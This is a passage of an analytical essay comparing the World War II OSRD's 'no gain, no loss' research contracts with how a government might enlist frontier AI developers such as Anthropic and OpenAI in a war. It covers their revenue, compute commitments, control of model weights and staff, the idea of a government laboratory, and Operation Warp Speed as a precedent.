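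The OSRD could also usually look elsewhere if a company refused, because it had hundreds of contractors and many of its problems suited more than one laboratory. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and in wartime the government might not have time to help another one catch up. A refusal would do more damage than it did in 1940. This would strengthen an AI company's position in negotiations, but it would also give officials more reason to issue an order instead.

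## What revenue and investors do to a cost-only contract

Western Electric could lend the OSRD some engineers and go on making telephone equipment. Whether a frontier AI developer could do the same depends on what its researchers and chips would otherwise earn. The best evidence on this is the prospectus for Anthropic's first public share sale, published on October 26, 2026, in which the company had to disclose its revenue, cash, ownership and computing contracts. Less is public about OpenAI, and much of that comes from leaked accounts and reports of investor presentations.

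### The condition as an inequality

In symbols, the participation condition for a contractor that is free to refuse is

*P* + *B* ≥ *C* + *F* + *L*

Here *P* is the government's payment and *B* is the value of all other benefits, such as reputation, useful knowledge or the satisfaction of helping to win a war. On the right, *C* is the cost of the work, *F* is the profit the same people and equipment would have earned elsewhere, and *L* covers any other losses, such as a trade secret reaching a competitor.

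"No gain, no loss" set *P* equal to *C*, so the two cancel out and leave *B* ≥ *F* + *L*. For a university in 1940, *F* was close to zero. The benefits only had to outweigh the disruption to teaching and research, so payment at cost was enough. A radio manufacturer had some profit to lose, but it could also hope for production orders, which added to *B*.

*F* can be large even for an AI developer that loses money, as most do. Forgone profit depends on what the diverted staff and chips would have earned, and a company can make a large profit on each sale but lose money overall because it spends even more on research. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the first half of 2026. Mint, reprinting the Wall Street Journal, reports that it made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

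### What a developer's capacity earns

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and the company had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but The Indian Express attributes $72.4 billion of this to an accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares. Anthropic did not spend that money; the charge grew because the company had become more valuable.

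Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that left an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to the partners that resell its models. Research on future models was the main source of the operating loss. Anthropic also told investors that its customers consistently wanted more computing capacity than it had, so its data centers, unlike a physics building in 1940, had no spare room for war work.

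Suppose the government took over computing capacity that cost Anthropic $100 million and paid the company $100 million for it. In the second quarter of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on compute brought in an average of $2.08 in revenue. At that rate, the company would lose about $208 million in revenue and be about $108 million worse off, before any savings on sales costs. That average includes chips used for research, which bring in no immediate revenue. If the government instead took capacity that had been serving customers, Anthropic would lose closer to $680 million in revenue and be about $450 million worse off, even after saving on marketing and partner fees.

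Anthropic could limit the damage by taking the capacity from training, research and internal use, which accounted for at least two-thirds of its compute, and keep its customers. But its next model would be late or weaker, and Anthropic told investors that it needs better models to attract customers. It could also rent replacement capacity, as it did in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Short-term compute cost much more than its long-term contracts, so if the government reimbursed the original price, Anthropic would have to pay the difference. The third-quarter purchases also lowered Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, so the $108 million estimate may be somewhat high for later periods.

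OpenAI's losses are much larger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites reports of an investor presentation that put its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. For 2025, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a loss of $21 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for the same year, based on leaked audited accounts. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion gives the $21 billion loss, so the rest of Zitron's figure must come from items outside the company's operations.

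These losses could undercut the claim that payment at cost would not be enough. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, twice its revenue. If the government had taken over a tenth of the whole company for those three months and reimbursed a tenth of its spending, OpenAI would have received about $2.1 billion and lost perhaps $1 billion in sales, so on paper it would have gained from working at cost.

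Much therefore depends on what counts as cost. The OSRD did not reimburse the years of research that a company had done before it signed. An auditor following that practice would accept the cost of chips, electricity and salaries for the military work, but might well reject a share of the research on OpenAI's next commercial model. Even full reimbursement would leave OpenAI with fewer customers while it is trying to grow. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to $105 billion. Most of the profit OpenAI gave up would have come in later years, and payment for this year's costs would not replace it.

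### The Pentagon's contracts beside the companies' revenue

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The contracts were for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), so each company could receive an average of at most $100 million a year. The table compares that average with the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue comes from the blog thezvi's analysis of the company's prospectus.

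| Company and period | Revenue | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate | $40 billion | 0.25% |

At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the full $200 million ceiling equals about 26 hours of sales. OSRD contracts, by contrast, were worth several times MIT's own research budget. As a share of Anthropic's revenue, the ceiling fell by a factor of more than seven in about a year, because revenue grew and the ceiling did not.

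The ratio is limited evidence, because a ceiling is the most the government may pay, and a peacetime contract for prototypes is a poor guide to what it would offer in a major war. But the comparison would change little even if the government matched the OSRD's spending. The office spent over $9 billion in 2022 dollars during the entire war, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026.

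All four companies accepted the contracts anyway. A contract worth 1 or 2 percent of revenue can still pay for the work it requires, and it may bring contacts and a reputation that help with later sales. The companies also did not have to hand over much of their capacity, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence that they would hand over a tenth or a half of it.

### What shareholders can insist on

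Anthropic now answers to public shareholders as well as private ones. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. The public offering raised $81.31 billion, a record for a stock-market debut, according to Reuters's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including a private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The founders sold about 2 percent of the shares in the public offering, so the company received about $105 billion before fees.

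Shareholders could object if a company used its chips for work that earned no profit. The directors of an American company owe it and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, but courts rarely overturn a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. A board could defend a cost-only contract as a way to win later orders or avoid harsher treatment by the government.

Anthropic's board has more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes this as a requirement to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors could therefore accept less money for a war contract they believed served responsible development, or turn down a lucrative one they thought conflicted with it.

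Outside shareholders also have little voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. The seven founders own only about 10 percent of the company but jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4 percent of the stock, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports, but their shares carry no votes. If the founders and the trust wanted to do war work at cost, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them.

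Investors could still refuse to provide more money, which is probably the stronger constraint. Some of Anthropic's financing already becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. Under a deal from March 2026, it can issue the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying Fortune, reports that the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if the company misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. A large contract at cost would bring Anthropic closer to that penalty, because it would replace sales made at a much higher price.

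OpenAI is private but hopes to list its shares in 2027. Until then it has to persuade investors to cover its losses, mainly by pointing to its rapid growth in commercial revenue.

### Computing bills that continue regardless

Universities in 1940 mostly owned their laboratories, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity under multiyear contracts. Published totals for these contracts differ widely. The October prospectus redacted the overall figure, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out, so reporters used partial totals or added up the separate agreements themselves. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arrived at $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases.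 The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. Anthropic disclosed the total in an amended filing on November 2, which Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) describes in detail.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases of compute and infrastructure; most estimates of the separate deals came later | Hoffman and colleagues |
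| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing from six suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI unit | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | Those cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| Up to $807 billion | Compute, chips and data centers, including spending that depends on conditions | The Indian Express |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of contracts and leases, running to 2045 | Infobae |

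The November figure replaces the others, although a later filing raised it slightly, to $900.9 billion. It still excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic may be able to avoid about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, because that part depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. For example, either side can end the agreement with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The other $680 billion or so, 76 percent of the total, has no such provisions. The proportion was similar in an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September that about 80 percent of the total at that time was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

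Under its contract with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on cloud services by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The agreements with Google and Microsoft have similar terms, and the three minimums add up to $276.2 billion.

Drug companies paid for their own penicillin work in the 1940s, including $22 million for plants (roughly $370 million in 2022 dollars), which they split among themselves. A similar contribution from an AI company could cost far more. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, almost all of it for compute, so giving the military a tenth of its capacity for that year without payment would cost about $7 billion. Anthropic would have to pay its suppliers that amount while also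 giving up about $14.5 billion in sales, based on its average revenue per compute dollar in the second quarter.

Payment at cost would cover the $7 billion but not the remaining $7.5 billion of lost revenue, and some customers might not return. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion in future purchases. If military priority slowed a customer's service, the customer could move to a competitor, and Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google the same amount.

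Anthropic could survive a year of this. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale then brought in another $105 billion. Together, these would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate. But Anthropic owes $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, so its payments are due to rise to an average of about $116 billion a year after the first twelve months. It can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending, and a large cost-only contract would make both harder.

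### Benefits other than payment

A government can offer a company benefits that would not appear in a contract's price. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and lenders would probably charge less if they believed the government would not let the company fail. Banks and investment firms are providing $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. If government support cut the interest rate on that sum by one percentage point and the saving reached Anthropic, it would be worth $630 million a year, over six times the average annual ceiling of the company's Pentagon contract. Officials can also speed up permits for data centers and their power connections.

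*The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, argues that benefits like these explain why OpenAI's chief executive might welcome a government stake in the company. The piece is hostile to the idea and guesses at Altman's motives, but it correctly identifies several things that a developer with huge bills would value. A company might accept a contract at cost in exchange for them, but it would then no longer be working on the OSRD's terms, because the government would be giving it a commercial return through cheaper loans and faster permits.

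Some executives appear to want a larger government role for its own sake. In early 2026 Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," in a remark that SoylentNews reposted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman thought nationalization was not very likely and called for a close partnership instead. In the same discussion, someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, answered "No" and explained that OpenAI controlled which models it deployed.

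In July 2026 Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their shares (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Such a gift would reduce the other shareholders' claim on the company by a twentieth, but OpenAI could still use all its chips for its own customers. His suggestion is not an offer to do war work without profit.

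Companies sometimes put security ahead of immediate revenue. Anthropic postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The delay also protected the company's most valuable property, so it is only modest evidence of what Anthropic would give up for the country. But because the founders have voting power, their convictions could matter more than they would at an ordinary company, especially if the country were under attack.

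### How a war could end the developers' independence

The comparison so far has assumed that the companies' commercial business would continue through a war. A war over Taiwan might stop much of it, because the developers' plans depend on a steady supply of chips from the island's factories. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic expects more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. If the factories closed or ships could not leave Taiwan, much of the new capacity would not arrive, nor would the revenue investors expect from it.

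Investment could disappear just as quickly. On November 5, 2026, in peacetime, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent. The price range prospective buyers were discussing for Anthropic dropped from $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion. A war between the United States and China would surely frighten investors much more. Suppliers would have trouble too, because some rely on borrowed money to buy chips and build data centers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if this financing failed, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

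Customers might cut back at the same time. A recession would reduce their budgets, and customers that pay by use could lower their bills immediately. OpenAI would probably need help first, since it was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic's larger reserves would give it more time. Google could draw on its other businesses, though a war would hurt them as well.

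But the effect on revenue is hard to predict. If no new chips arrived, existing ones would become scarcer, and customers who rely on AI might pay more to keep access. Developers would presumably not have to pay for capacity that suppliers failed to deliver. If the loss of chips hurt the economy more than it reduced demand for AI, the remaining data centers could even become more profitable. *F* would then rise, and the government would have to offer more.

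If commercial demand did collapse, *F* would fall towards zero and a developer would start to resemble a university in 1940, with expensive facilities and few other buyers. It might then gladly accept payment at cost. But the government would have to decide which costs to pay. If it paid only for the chips it used, the company might go bankrupt on the rest of its contracts. If it covered all the company's costs, Anthropic's bills for the first year alone would be about $70 billion, more than seven times what the OSRD spent in the whole war, even after adjusting for inflation.

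## Who holds the computers, the models and the staff

A government that paid all of Anthropic's bills would still not own the chips or the models, and the researchers could still resign. The OSRD had more control over its largest projects because it paid for the equipment, and sometimes for the whole laboratory, and brought in scientists from across the country. If MIT had withdrawn from radar research, the government could in principle have moved the equipment and most of the staff to another university, whereas an AI developer that withdrew would keep the model and most of the people who know how to improve it.

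### How the office created a laboratory

In the autumn of 1940 the NDRC's radar specialists wanted a central laboratory for microwave radar, which uses radio waves short enough for the antenna to fit on an aircraft. They first considered putting it at Bolling Field, a military airfield in Washington. But the NDRC had no authority to run a laboratory itself, so on October 25 it approved a contract with MIT, with $455,000 in initial funding. MIT provided space and handled security and accounts, while the laboratory's own scientists directed the research.

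Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist who turned down the job of director, recruited many of the Radiation Laboratory's first staff from people he knew through building particle accelerators. At a lunch in Boston on October 30, about two dozen of them signed secrecy agreements before they learned what the laboratory was for. About 20 scientists were at work in November. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA and other companies later exchanged technical staff with the laboratory. By August 1945 it had 3,897 employees, including 1,189 scientists and engineers, and its floor space had grown fortyfold.

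Few of the physicists had worked on radar, but they knew high-frequency electronics from their accelerators. This was enough to start with because no American had yet built a microwave radar. British scientists had also helped by showing the Americans the cavity magnetron in September 1940, a microwave source about a thousand times as powerful as the alternatives. The NDRC's specialists had spent the summer looking for such a source without success.

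Gross and Sampat explain that where the office had supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, it also presumed that the government would own the resulting patents. The large university laboratories therefore worked under the clause that several companies had refused.

### The draft as a reason to join

Congress introduced conscription in September 1940, just before the laboratory began hiring. The OSRD later set up an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' employees, so a young physicist who joined a war laboratory had a good chance of staying out of uniform. Few scientists would have wanted to admit joining for this reason, so it is hard to know how many did. Deferments probably did more to keep scientists from leaving than to recruit them, because they depended on the job and a man who resigned could soon be drafted.

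The protection was incomplete. Microwave radar relied on young scientists, because many older ones lacked the training, and the armed forces wanted young men too. In spring 1944 the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the Radiation Laboratory. Compton complained to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low," and the men stayed only after Bush and his office intervened. Time reported that draft boards had begun calling up young scientists their laboratories considered irreplaceable. The secretary of the American Chemical Society called this sabotage.

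The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, so the government could offer AI researchers this protection only if Congress first restored the draft. The government would then have some leverage over the developers' younger American staff. It could also choose which laboratories to protect, presumably including any laboratory of its own.

### Chips and their landlords

The government has lost its lead in research equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of large AI computer systems rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The real gap may be wider, because companies publish less about their systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that public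 capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. At those rates, public capacity grows 34-fold in six years and private capacity 387-fold.

Government spending on AI is similarly small. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, fourteen times as much.

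The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The table lists these estimates alongside the hardware's main owners, which Epoch AI identified in separate work.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
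|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | The developer itself (then called xAI), now part of SpaceX |

The usage figures are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose compute could be between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Ownership is clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, although Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

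A government that wanted to use Anthropic's model much more might therefore have to deal with Amazon and Google too. Anthropic could give up some of the capacity it already rents, but only Amazon and Google could add more without waiting for new chips, and they would have to take it from other customers or their own products. They also control the buildings, the power supply and physical access to the machines. Google has a further interest in any such negotiation because it competes with Anthropic as well as renting it computers and owning shares in it.

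The government could also benefit from dealing with the companies that own the computers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. In a war, officials might prefer to obtain those chips, either by paying for them or under the Defense Production Act, without interrupting the developers' research. This option may not last. Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of all compute within a few years.

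### What the government's own machines could do

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have run some of the world's most powerful computers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, one of them, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019, at 13 megawatts. By 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, at 280 megawatts. OpenAI's whole fleet reached about 1,900 megawatts at the end of that year.

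If the department filled a 13-megawatt site with chips that matched OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, the site would hold the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s, or 0.7 percent of OpenAI's capacity. The department has built larger machines since Summit, but even ten such sites would have only 7 percent. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100 equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One site might therefore slowly complete a single run of that size.

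Running an existing model takes much less computing power. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion people, or more than 1,100 people for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, a 12,000-chip site could serve over 13 million people, several times the Defense Department's workforce. Military work such as searching enemy networks for weaknesses could use far more compute per person than ordinary chat, which would reduce the number served. Still, if the government had the weights, it could probably use its own machines to run a frontier model for a good deal of secret work and to adapt the model to military data.

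### A product that already exists

The OSRD paid for research because the devices it wanted did not exist. AI developers already sell their models, so a government at war may want the current models more than it wants new research.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model and the military sends it questions. The large cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, so an agency might buy access from one of them instead. In either case, the developer's terms of use would still apply.

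The military might also want the model changed. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, wrote *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The essay describes an invented case in which the government gets Anthropic's latest model without the disputed terms of use, but the model still refuses some requests. It will not help with work that might lead to automated killing, or sort intercepted messages that might come from domestic surveillance. Anthropic's training built these refusals into the weights, so there is no separate filter to switch off. The contract would give the government the legal right to use the model as it liked, but the government would still need someone to retrain it.

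With a copy of the weights and enough skilled staff, the military could do the retraining itself, run the model on secret networks and keep using it if the developer withdrew. A developer can copy the weights for almost nothing and keep the original, which may make them seem easier to share than a team of engineers. But it has good reason to refuse to share them, because a leaked copy would let a competitor or an enemy run the model without paying for the years of research behind it.

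The government can offer AI companies help protecting their model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without such help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A company might accept closer government involvement in return for this protection, particularly in a war, when theft would be more likely.

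Holding the weights would make the government independent only for a while. jhallard expects a model the military obtained this way to fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. An older model might be good enough for jobs where reliability matters more than the latest abilities, such as planning supply routes. But a small advantage can matter a great deal in cyber operations, so the military would soon want the next model and need the developer again.

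### Staff who can leave

The people who could build the next model have little financial reason to take a government job. At the Radiation Laboratory, scientists on leave from a university received pay tied to their old salaries, and those from industry earned more. The differences caused enough resentment that the laboratory introduced selective raises in 1942. Tying pay to previous earnings would be very expensive today. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, and jhallard writes that Meta offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

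Even so, the government could probably afford the people it needed most. Paying 200 leading researchers $20 million each a year would cost $4 billion annually, less than a tenth of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Officials might struggle to defend such salaries while soldiers were fighting for ordinary pay. A university or company running the laboratory under contract could at least avoid the civil service pay scale.

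Money may also be a weak way to attract these researchers. According to jhallard, many of the most important ones are already rich and care more about a company's purpose and how interesting the problem is. They can also leave easily, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. A developer's management therefore has to consider whether a military contract would drive away people it can't replace. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

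That protest took place in peacetime, over a contract that was minor for Google. An attack on American forces would change many people's minds, as Pearl Harbor did, and some researchers might volunteer for work they had opposed. But the government could not count on this in a war that much of the public did not support.

jhallard writes that a meaningful share of frontier developers' staff hold work visas or dual citizenship. Secret work usually requires a security clearance, which most foreign nationals can't get, and in a war with China officials would be especially wary of Chinese citizens. A company that took on a lot of secret work would have to divide its research teams, and some of its best people might be excluded from that work.

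Visas could also give the government some of the influence that the draft gave the OSRD. The government could speed up renewals for people who worked at approved laboratories, or make it harder for others to stay. But people whose right to stay was threatened could easily move abroad, whereas a scientist who gave up a deferment in the 1940s could still be drafted into the Army.

The staff's bargaining power may not last, because the developers are trying to automate as much of their own research as possible. jhallard thinks a government would find it much easier to manage a company with fifteen executives and largely automated research than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. Nobody knows how quickly the research will be automated, or whether that will ever include the work of the most senior researchers.

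### Could the government build its own laboratory?

If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could try to create a new laboratory, as the OSRD did at MIT. The idea has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse examines what such a project would need in order to be safe but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

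Newcomers have caught up before. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2026 jhallard thought it might be among the three or four companies at the frontier. A government would have more money than either company had when it started, and it could rent chips that others now use less urgently. jhallard thinks existing capacity could change hands within weeks, whereas orders for new chips take months or years. The laboratory could also begin with a model whose weights are free to download, or with a copy of a developer's model, much as the Radiation Laboratory began with the British magnetron.

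These precedents give a rough estimate of what the government would need. xAI took two to three years to get near the frontier. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, and the three largest developers in Epoch AI's estimates had between 1.2 million and 1.7 million each. jhallard's figure of 200 irreplaceable researchers is only illustrative, but it suggests a core of a few hundred people, supported by many more engineers. The total could plausibly be close to the Radiation Laboratory's 1,189 scientists and engineers.

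Chips may be easier to get than people. Meta spent heavily to recruit researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but, in jhallard's judgment, had not caught back up with the leaders by early 2026. Much of what makes a team successful is unwritten knowledge of what to try and which results to trust, and hiring a few members of several teams may not reproduce it. Anthropic had an advantage because a group of colleagues left OpenAI together. A government laboratory would have a better chance if it could attract a whole team, but losing that team would badly damage the company.

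The Radiation Laboratory at first took physicists from nuclear research, which could wait, and assigned them to a field where nobody in the country was ahead of them. A new AI laboratory, by contrast, would recruit from the companies whose models the military was already using. If its staff took two years to become productive, the country could have weaker AI in the meantime. The OSRD met a similar limit by 1944, when no unoccupied scientists were left and contractors could take on new problems only by dropping existing ones.

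A new government laboratory would also lack the developers' tools and customers. Researchers at these companies use their own models to write software, which speeds up work on the next model. jhallard cites reports that xAI's staff relied on Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic ended their access. Developers also learn from how millions of people use their products, and a secret laboratory would have nothing comparable to learn from. The government might therefore have to ask the companies to help it build a competing laboratory.

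In peacetime the new laboratory would also have to catch up with companies that keep adding computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a data center designed to match the record when construction began would have about a tenth of the record capacity two years later. A war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan would slow everyone's growth and make the companies easier to catch, but the government would then depend on chips already in the country, most of which belong to the companies it was trying to do without.

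Even the Radiation Laboratory needed years to have its full effect. Its first radar set worked within two months, and in May 1941 it demonstrated a radar that could follow an aircraft automatically and aim anti-aircraft guns. The finished version had its greatest success against German flying bombs in the summer of 1944. The United States had it in time partly because the laboratory started work about thirteen months before Pearl Harbor. A government that founded an AI laboratory only after a war began would probably have to rely on the companies' models for at least the first two years of the war.

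## Paying commercial terms, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The OSRD's policy was "no gain, no loss," which covered contractors' costs without paying them a profit. A wartime agency today that depended on AI developers' models could pay them a profit from the start. This is the strongest case for contract mobilization, because it addresses the profit that developers would otherwise forgo.

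### Adding a profit to the contract

The smallest change to an OSRD contract would be to add a fixed fee. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee agreed before the work starts. The fee stays the same if costs rise, so the contractor gains nothing by overspending. This suits research because, as Bush said in 1945, neither side can know beforehand what the work will cost. US law caps the fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development, and at 10 percent for most other work.

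A maximum fee of 15 percent would be far too little for a frontier AI developer. If computing capacity cost Anthropic $100 million, reimbursement plus the fee would come to $115 million. That is $93 million less than the average revenue from such capacity in the second quarter of 2026, before any savings on sales costs. If the chips had been serving customers, the loss would be around $435 million.

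The government could instead pay the market price. Developers already sell access to their models, and an agency can buy a commercial product without auditing the seller's costs. Replacing a year's revenue from a tenth of Anthropic's capacity would cost about $14.5 billion, less than 2 percent of an annual defense budget of roughly $900 billion. Half the capacity would cost about $73 billion at the same rate, and probably more, because customers who lost service might never come back. These are large sums for peacetime, but the United States devoted more than a third of its economic output to the military in 1944.

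The government could also guarantee a purchase, promising to buy a set quantity at a set price if the product meets an agreed standard. The company still runs the risk that its product will fail, but it has a buyer if the product succeeds. An AI developer might value a promise to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity over several years, whether or not the armed forces used it all. Anthropic has made similar promises to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a government commitment would help it keep them.

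Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2025 that AI companies would willingly join a government project only if it let them profit. Their revenue has grown since then, which strengthens his argument because a developer now gives up more by working at cost.

Profit motivates a company only if it expects to keep the money. In 1942 Congress let the armed forces reopen contracts that had turned out too profitable, and it taxed excess profits at 90 percent. Voters whose children are fighting tend to resent companies that grow rich from the war. A developer that signed at commercial rates in the first month of a war would have to allow for the chance of a similar law in the second year.

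### Operation Warp Speed

The best modern precedent for enlisting profit-making companies quickly is Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020 to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021. Officials backed several companies at once because they expected some of the vaccines to fail, and they paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The table shows the main early agreements.

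| Company | Early commitment | US authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $955 million for development, $1.5 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million for development, $1 billion for 100 million doses | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for development and 100 million doses | July 2022 |
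| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion for development and 300 million doses | None |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Up to $2.1 billion for development and 100 million doses | None |

These commitments add up to almost $11 billion. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, but two were in use within seven months of the announcement. Production was slower than planned, and by the end of January 2021 the companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the target. Even so, the program is strong evidence that a government can get urgent work out of large companies by paying them well.

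Gross and Sampat contrast the program with wartime penicillin, where the companies bore most of the risk. Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, needed the government's money to run large trials and build up production. Pfizer was rich enough to turn down development money, which its chief executive said would have brought bureaucracy. It accepted only a guaranteed purchase that paid nothing unless regulators authorized the vaccine. A frontier AI developer is closer to Pfizer than to Moderna, and it might also prefer to sell a finished product and keep officials out of its laboratories.

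Besides payment, the companies required legal protection from lawsuits over side effects. No reasonable price could have covered that risk, so the government shielded manufacturers from most such lawsuits under a declaration it had issued early in the pandemic.

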